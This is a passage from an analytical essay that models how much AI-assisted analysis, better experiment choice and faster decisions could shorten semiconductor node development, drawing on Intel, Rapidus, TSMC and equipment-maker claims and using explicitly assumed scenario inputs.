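Analysts outside Intel were more optimistic. In July, TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) reported that BlueFin Research Partners estimated Intel had solved its yield problems. BlueFin thought defect density was probably near the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre typical of mature nodes, and put the two sites' combined output at about 30,000 wafers a month.

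BlueFin's estimate is hard to reconcile with Tan's later figure. At 0.1 random defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip would yield 90%, while a 70% yield on the same chip corresponds to a defect density of about 0.36. Both could be right if Tan counted only chips good enough to sell, or if he meant a much larger chip. Unless the chip's size and the definition of yield are known, BlueFin's estimate is weak evidence that 18A has matured.

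Intel still uses its development site for early production. TechSpot reported that Intel had begun risk production of 18A-P in Oregon and would move the process to the newer Fab 62 once it qualified. Intel plans to start high-volume production of 14A in Oregon too, with Ohio as the second site. This resembles Multiplex's approach, in which the developers stay with the process through its first ramp.

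### Rapidus and IBM's process

Rapidus faces a harder transfer because IBM developed its 2-nanometre process for research and has no volume fab for Rapidus to copy. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to IBM's US sites for training. By June 2025, about half had returned to prepare for production in Hokkaido, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Rapidus’ 2nm Chip Mass Production ‘Progressing as Expected’* (2025). By February 2026, IBM also had about ten engineers in Hokkaido, Tom's Hardware reported.

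Rapidus processes wafers one at a time at every step, so it can't exactly copy IBM's process where IBM used a batch machine. It hopes single-wafer processing will be an advantage, because engineers can record the conditions for each wafer separately and AI can search these records for machines that are drifting or settings that cause defects. Jacobs explains in *Japan wants back into the chip race* that Rapidus argues this will lower defect density and speed up the yield ramp.

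The idea is plausible. If 100 wafers share a furnace, they also share its temperature, so engineers get data from only one run. If engineers heat the wafers one at a time, they get 100 runs, and small differences between those runs can show which temperature works best. But if single-wafer machines are slower, the fab needs more of them, and engineers have more chambers to match. Recording more data about each step also doesn't help much until the wafers have working circuits to compare.

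Rapidus hadn't published a yield by August 2026, so its claim of a faster yield ramp remains untested. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the company was having significant difficulty using EUV to develop its transistors, in addition to the missed target for working memory.

On 3 December, Rapidus postponed mass production of some advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* (CNA). It still plans to make others in the year ending March 2028. A spokesperson said the delay was due to customers' rising requirements, which the company's design kit can't yet meet. ANSA's summary of the Nikkei report also mentions technical difficulties. According to the summary, the delayed AI chips are expected to bring the largest orders, and the standard chips will be made only in limited volumes. If so, Rapidus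 will have fewer wafers to learn from when it most needs them, at the start of its ramp.

### What AI could speed up during the ramp

AI has more data to work with during the ramp than at any earlier stage. A program can compare the yields of thousands of wafers by chamber and list the chambers most likely to be at fault within minutes. It can also suggest small changes to each chamber's settings to bring their results closer together. Kanarik and colleagues thought algorithms would suit this kind of retuning. Engineers still have to stop the machine, replace a worn part or run test wafers to confirm the change.

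Better scheduling can shorten queues, but the gain is limited if the fab has to keep its machines busy. If a scheduling program cut the cycle time from 120 days to 108, the first wafers with a corrected recipe would finish at most 12 days earlier. The program can't shorten a furnace run or an etch, and wafers that have already gone through a faulty step may be beyond repair.

New machines also take a long time to arrive and install, even when the chipmaker already knows the recipe. TSMC has made N3 chips in volume since the end of 2022. By mid-October 2026, it had finished the building for its second Arizona fab, which will add N3 capacity, and was installing machines. It still planned volume production there only for the third quarter of 2027, 张 reported. In Hokkaido, Rapidus began construction in September 2023 and installed its EUV machines in December 2024. According to Tom's Hardware,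 it made its first successful exposures by April 2025, about four months after installation.

The table shows how faster learning would affect output if machine deliveries limit how quickly wafer production can grow. It uses Rapidus's planned rise from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, with assumed values in between. In the table, yield rises from 50% to 80% over the year without AI, and twice as fast with AI until it reaches 80%. The last two columns show the number of wafers multiplied by the yield.

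| Quarter | Wafers per month | Normal yield | Yield with AI | Normal output | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,000 | 50% | 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 12,000 | 60% | 70% | 7,200 | 8,400 |
| Third | 18,000 | 70% | 80% | 12,600 | 14,400 |
| Fourth | 25,000 | 80% | 80% | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The fab makes 7% more working chips over the year but reaches full output in the same quarter, so the ramp is no shorter. The extra chips may still be very valuable, especially if customers are short of them.

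AI could shorten the ramp if low yield were delaying the installation of more machines. Suppose managers won't install more until the yield reaches 70%. In the table, the yield reaches that level in the second quarter with AI instead of the third, so each later expansion could start up to three months earlier, provided suppliers can deliver the machines by then.

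## How much of the whole calendar AI could remove

Faster analysis can halve the length of a short loop, but it hardly helps a ramp that is waiting for machines. The time saved on a whole node therefore depends on what is on the critical path, which chipmakers don't publish. The rough model below can still show which assumptions matter. It reuses the illustrative durations from the individual stages and covers six years, the rough estimate for A14.

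### Six years of learning cycles

The model calculates each stage in the same way:

stage time = cycles × (processing + measurement + analysis + decision) + fixed waits

The model includes only cycles that have to run one after another. A team that starts a full-flow lot every week will start about 140 during integration, but most run side by side, so the model includes 11 cycles. It also leaves out customer design and most reliability tests, because they happen alongside the stages in the table. All durations are in days, and processing includes masks and packaging.

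| Stage | Cycles | Processing | Measurement | Analysis | Decision | Fixed waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | 5 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 84 | 364 |
| Module development | 26 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 364 |
| Integration | 11 | 70 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 979 |
| Final qualification | 1 | 70 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 42 | 126 |
| Risk production | 2 | 120 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 79 | 357 |
| Whole calendar | | 1,184 | 117 | 412 | 272 | 205 | 2,190 |

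Few of these inputs come from sources. The 42-day wait is the length of JEDEC's 1,000-hour life test, and the 120 days are Koike's figure for an ordinary lot. The six-year total rests on TSMC's plans and press reports. Every other duration and all the cycle counts are assumed. The 11 full-flow cycles and the 79-day wait for machines were set so that the total comes to six years.

In this model, processing takes 54% of the calendar, and analysis and decisions together take 31%. The life test, which software can't speed up, takes only 2%.

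### The ceiling on faster analysis

Suppose analysis and decisions take 30% of the critical path. If AI made them instant, development would take 30% less time, making it 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. That is the most AI could gain by speeding up this work. If AI made the same work ten times as fast, development would be 1.37 times as fast.

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) applies this formula to chip design. If writing the design takes 20% of a project, a tool that does it 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. Wang adds that even this gain disappears if the tool's work isn't on the critical path.

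With the model's 31%, the ceiling on the speedup is 1.45. If full-flow lots spent 120 days in the fab instead of 60, fewer cycles would fit into the same 979 days of integration, and the ceiling would fall to 1.40. If finding causes took 41% of integration, as in the 2001 roadmap's plan, the ceiling would rise to 1.74, still well below 2.

The time for a short loop matters less. One real trial of an etch recipe takes half a day, according to slides from Lam Research, while the model allows six days for processing and measurement. Using half a day would shorten module development by 143 days but raise the ceiling only to 1.50.

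Very large speed-ups of mental work therefore save little extra time. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed published examples from biomedicine and estimated that AI could make research about twice as fast today and might eventually make mental work up to 100 times faster. In the model, making mental work 100 times faster instead of ten times faster saves another 62 days, or less than 3% of the node's calendar.

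They also estimated speed-ups of up to 25 times for physical tasks, but several of their examples compare robots with people working by hand. Leading-edge fabs already move and process wafers automatically, so that part of the estimate probably doesn't apply to them. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI would make designing and running experiments much faster, even in biomedicine.

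### Fewer cycles, and more answers from each lot

AI can exceed the ceiling only if development needs fewer cycles. Avoiding one full-flow cycle saves 89 days, about as much as making analysis and decisions ten times faster across seven cycles.

One way to avoid cycles is to choose better experiments or replace some with simulation. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) describes agents that tuned atomic layer deposition, the method Intel used for its high-k insulator. They usually averaged 10 to 15 experiments, almost ten times fewer than an earlier statistical method from the same research, but that method optimised the purge times as well as the doses. The agents also used about as many experiments as researchers report when they measure such a process, so this is weak evidence that AI would save an experienced engineer many trials.

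The other way is to answer more questions with each lot. If a lot has two unrelated faults and engineers find both at first metal, they can fix both in the next lot instead of using a separate lot for each. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* explains that experiments on wafers often deal with one type of failure at a time. Lam's software reduced several types of failure at once in a simulated nanosheet process and raised the yield from 1.6% to 87.2%. Those wafers were virtual and had only the faults that the simulation included.

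Neither study shows how many full-flow cycles a real node could skip. For the scenarios below, that number is a guess.

### Low, middle and high assumptions

The low scenario assumes that AI helps with analysis and saves a few short loops, while managers decide as slowly as before. The high scenario assumes that nearly everything works as AI's supporters hope. The middle scenario is a judgement rather than an average of forecasts.

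| Input | Today | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of analysis | 1 | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Assumed; Siemens's claim for finding causes is equivalent to 4–10 times |
| Speed of decisions | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 10 times | Assumed |
| Short loops | 26 | 23 | 20 | 13 | Assumed; high value borrows Lam's halved cost |
| Full-flow cycles with better experiments | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 | Assumed |
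| Full-flow cycles with more answers per lot as well | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 | Assumed |
| Wafer processing, measurement and fixed waits | As above | Same | Same | Same | Assumed |

The next table adds the three effects one after another. It gives the day on which the process is ready for volume production.

| Effects included | Today | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster analysis and decisions | 2,190 | 1,984 | 1,724 | 1,574 |
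| Fewer cycles as well | 2,190 | 1,948 | 1,592 | 1,257 |
| More answers per lot as well | 2,190 | 1,948 | 1,512 | 1,104 |
| Time saved on the process | | 11% | 31% | 50% |

Faster analysis and decisions account for most of the saving in every scenario, and a large part of the saving comes from pathfinding. In the middle scenario, pathfinding shrinks from 364 days to 161, provided the team doesn't use the extra time to explore more options.

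The number of full-flow cycles affects the result more than any other input, and it has the least evidence behind it. With every other input at its middle value, going from 11 cycles to 6 changes the result by 400 days. Varying decision speed across its range changes the result by 211 days, analysis speed by 150, and short loops by 88.

The closest published calculation is Wang's, which covers a single chip from specification to qualified product. His three scenarios save 14%, 32% and 50% of the time. These figures are close to those in the table above, but the match isn't evidence for either model because both use made-up inputs, which Wang openly acknowledges in his case. He reaches a similar conclusion about repeated work, arguing that avoiding a second round of fabrication may save more time than any faster tool.

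### When the fab becomes the bottleneck

A process that is ready early still needs a fab. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer who builds AI models for an American fab, puts construction at two to four years. Suppose it takes three years (1,095 days), and managers commit the money only after seeing the results of four full-flow cycles. At today's pace, they would commit on day 1,084 and the fab would be ready on day 2,179, just 11 days before the process.

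AI brings those four results forward too, but construction still takes three years.

| | Today | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process ready | Day 2,190 | Day 1,948 | Day 1,512 | Day 1,104 |
| Managers commit to the fab | Day 1,084 | Day 877 | Day 657 | Day 506 |
| Fab ready | Day 2,179 | Day 1,972 | Day 1,752 | Day 1,601 |
| Volume production starts | Day 2,190 | Day 1,972 | Day 1,752 | Day 1,601 |
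| Time saved | | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| Times faster | | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.37 |

Fab construction is now on the critical path in all three scenarios. In the high scenario, the process is ready 16 months before the fab. Halving the number of full-flow cycles that remain after the fourth would not shorten the overall calendar.

Managers could order the fab earlier, but to use the whole saving in the middle scenario, they would have to order it on day 417, when the first full-flow result arrives. In the high scenario, they would have to order it on day 9, long before engineers had chosen a transistor in pathfinding. A company might accept that risk for the building, which can serve more than one node, but it would be less willing to order specialised machines so early.

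The savings also depend on how fast the company builds the fab. If construction took two years, they would be 11%, 31% and 44%, and construction would limit the savings only in the high scenario. AI could plausibly remove between a tenth and a third of the six years, though reaching the upper half of that range would probably require earlier investment as well as better software. Designing the first products could also become the bottleneck, although AI can probably shorten chip design more easily than construction.

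Risk production grows from 16% of the process work today to 30% in the high scenario, because it hardly gets shorter while the total shrinks. Analysis and decisions fall to 5%, so even faster software would then save almost no time unless it also removed more cycles.

### A third of today's timeline

The boldest forecast comes from Shibo Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*. Chen, a senior architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, thinks development could credibly shrink to a third of its present length. He reports, without giving data, that teams now often contain in days design problems that once took weeks or even three months to fix, and that test-chip turnaround is starting to fall from months towards days.

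One third of a node's calendar would be 730 days. Even if analysis and decisions took no time, the fixed waits, the wafers for final qualification and the two cycles of risk production would take 525 days. With 13 short loops, the remaining 205 days would allow only one full-flow cycle, so all the modules would have to work together on the first attempt.

Processing wafers faster would shorten the schedule more than faster analysis could. If a fab achieved the cycle times Rapidus has promised, 15 days for hot lots and 50 for ordinary ones, ten full-flow cycles would fit into the 730 days, again assuming instant analysis. The process could then be ready in a third of the time, but a fab that takes three years to build could not be.

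Chen, however, is mainly writing about chips, and expects many projects to take six to nine months. That is much more plausible for a chip made with a finished process, because its designers need only one set of working wafers. In the earlier example, masks, a high-priority lot and packaging take about 80 days. But a shorter chip project doesn't mean the next node arrives sooner.

### What equipment makers and chipmakers promise

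Applied Materials has made a similarly ambitious claim for its EPIC research centre, unveiled in October 2026. The company expects to cut the time from concept to commercial use from 10–12 years to as little as six, according to *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (Oreskovic, 2026). Eight months earlier, it had put the traditional cycle at 10–15 years (Applied Materials, 2026), so the size of the promised saving depends on the starting figure.

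The full calendar also starts earlier than the model does, since a concept can spend years in research before pathfinding. If the work from pathfinding onwards still takes six years, a six-year total would leave no time for research, so both periods would have to shrink.

The company attributes the expected saving to letting chipmakers use new machines earlier, work beside its engineers and develop several steps in parallel, not to AI. Parallel work also saves time in the model. If module development ran entirely in parallel with pathfinding, the process would be ready 364 days earlier, which is more than the low scenario saves. In practice the two can only partly overlap, because module teams need to know which transistor they are building. The centre has only just opened, so its approach hasn't yet produced a finished node.

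Chipmakers have been more careful. Applied Materials quotes Intel executives on faster development in its announcement of their joint work, but gives no figure in months or years. TSMC's chief executive still says it takes five to seven years and there are no shortcuts. The middle scenario, at 4.8 years, is slightly below that range.

Many other claims concern a single task. Applied Materials says its software for simulating materials now runs up to ten times faster on NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA reports speedups of up to 35 times for simulating the shapes a process produces. If such simulations take a third of the analysis time in pathfinding, or 70 days, running them ten times faster would save 63 days and 35 times faster would save 68. Either saving is about 3% of the calendar. NVIDIA's *Alsemy Accelerates Chip Modeling From Months to Minutes With Physics-Informed AI* describes a bigger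 change, to the device models that circuit designers need. That could save months, but only where designers or process engineers are waiting for the model.

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, published a claim that virtual fabrication with Lam's SEMulator3D brings a new process to market earlier "by months". Avoiding one or two full-flow cycles would save that much time. The claim is plausible, since three months is only 4% of six years, but it comes from the product's supporters.

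Computers can run thousands of simulations at once, which a fab can't do with wafers. The number of cycles alone doesn't show this advantage. According to Lam's slides, a simulated etch trial takes eight minutes and costs 11 cents, while a real one takes half a day and costs $1,000. Lam used 240,533 simulations to train a neural network, which would take more than three and a half years to run one after another at eight minutes each.

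### Do experiments or decisions set the pace?

The Samsung engineer argues that physical experiments limit progress. A wafer takes months to finish, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of repeated runs to improve yield. Some faults appear only at high volume, and sensors may miss the signal that an AI system would need. He therefore expects that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, the growth rate of chip output would rise by only 20–30%.

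The engineer estimates that yearly growth in leading-edge capacity would rise from 14% to about 17–18%, which is little help in predicting how soon a new process will arrive. He calls this a guess, and he gives the output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. His argument about wafers is stronger than his numbers. In the model, doing analysis and making decisions at ten times human speed shortens the process work by 28%.

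But he treats the number of runs as largely fixed. If AI can't reduce that number, he is right that wafer processing time determines how long development takes. If AI halves the number of full-flow cycles, development becomes much faster even though each wafer takes as long as before.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes a broader version of his argument. It argues that every feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI has a built-in delay, and that the delay is probably longest for chip production.

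Shiely, who works for Siemens's chip software division, takes nearly the opposite view in *Manufacturing Intelligence*. He writes that deciding which results to trust is increasingly the limit, rather than running experiments. That doesn't fit the model's full-flow lots, where decisions take 7 of the 89 days. But he may well be right about pathfinding and short loops, where wafers take little or no time. Decision speed is also the model's second most influential input.

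His concern about trust matters for integration in another way. Tenfold faster analysis and decisions save 12.6 days per full-flow cycle. But if engineers act on one wrong answer from the software, the extra cycle takes 76 days and cancels the time saved by six correct answers. Spending two more days checking an AI diagnosis may therefore save time overall.

### Data that would replace the assumptions

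There is very little direct evidence on how much of the calendar AI could remove. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges the same gap for AI research, where nobody has measured how far time-consuming processes would hold back progress.

The most useful data would be time-stamped lot histories. For every development lot, a chipmaker would record when engineers asked the question the lot was meant to answer, when the lot started, how long it waited and ran at each machine, and when the measurements, analysis and decision were finished. The fab's systems can supply the wafer movements. The date of a decision is harder to find because it may be recorded only in an email or meeting minutes.

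A laboratory can publish this kind of breakdown quite easily. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) gives timings for one cycle of an automated experiment on thin films. Heating a strip took 15 seconds, the microscope image up to 2 seconds and the X-ray measurement about 10. Converting the data took another 15 seconds, and analysing them and choosing the next experiment took between 20 seconds and two minutes. Conversion, analysis and choice together took 56–83% of the cycle, compared with 16% for analysis and choice in the full-flow example. These times exclude depositing the film, which the researchers had to do beforehand.

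To identify the critical path, the records would need to show which later lot depended on each decision, as well as time stamps. With time stamps alone, a three-week delay in an unimportant experiment would look as serious as one that stopped the whole node. Wang makes the same point about chip design, where the total running time of separate tools can't replace a record of which task waited for which.

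With such records from one finished node, a chipmaker could count the full-flow cycles that had to run in sequence. It could then mark the ones AI might have avoided, which are those that repeated an earlier fault, tested an idea that existing data already ruled out, or found only one of several faults present. If almost none of those cycles were marked, that would fit the low scenario. About a fifth would fit the middle scenario, and nearly half would fit the high one.

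Even this judgement would rely on hindsight. A fairer test would randomly assign similar faults to teams with and without the AI system and count the days until a repair worked on wafers. The results would have to include faults that a team never solved, since leaving them out would make the faster team look better than it was.
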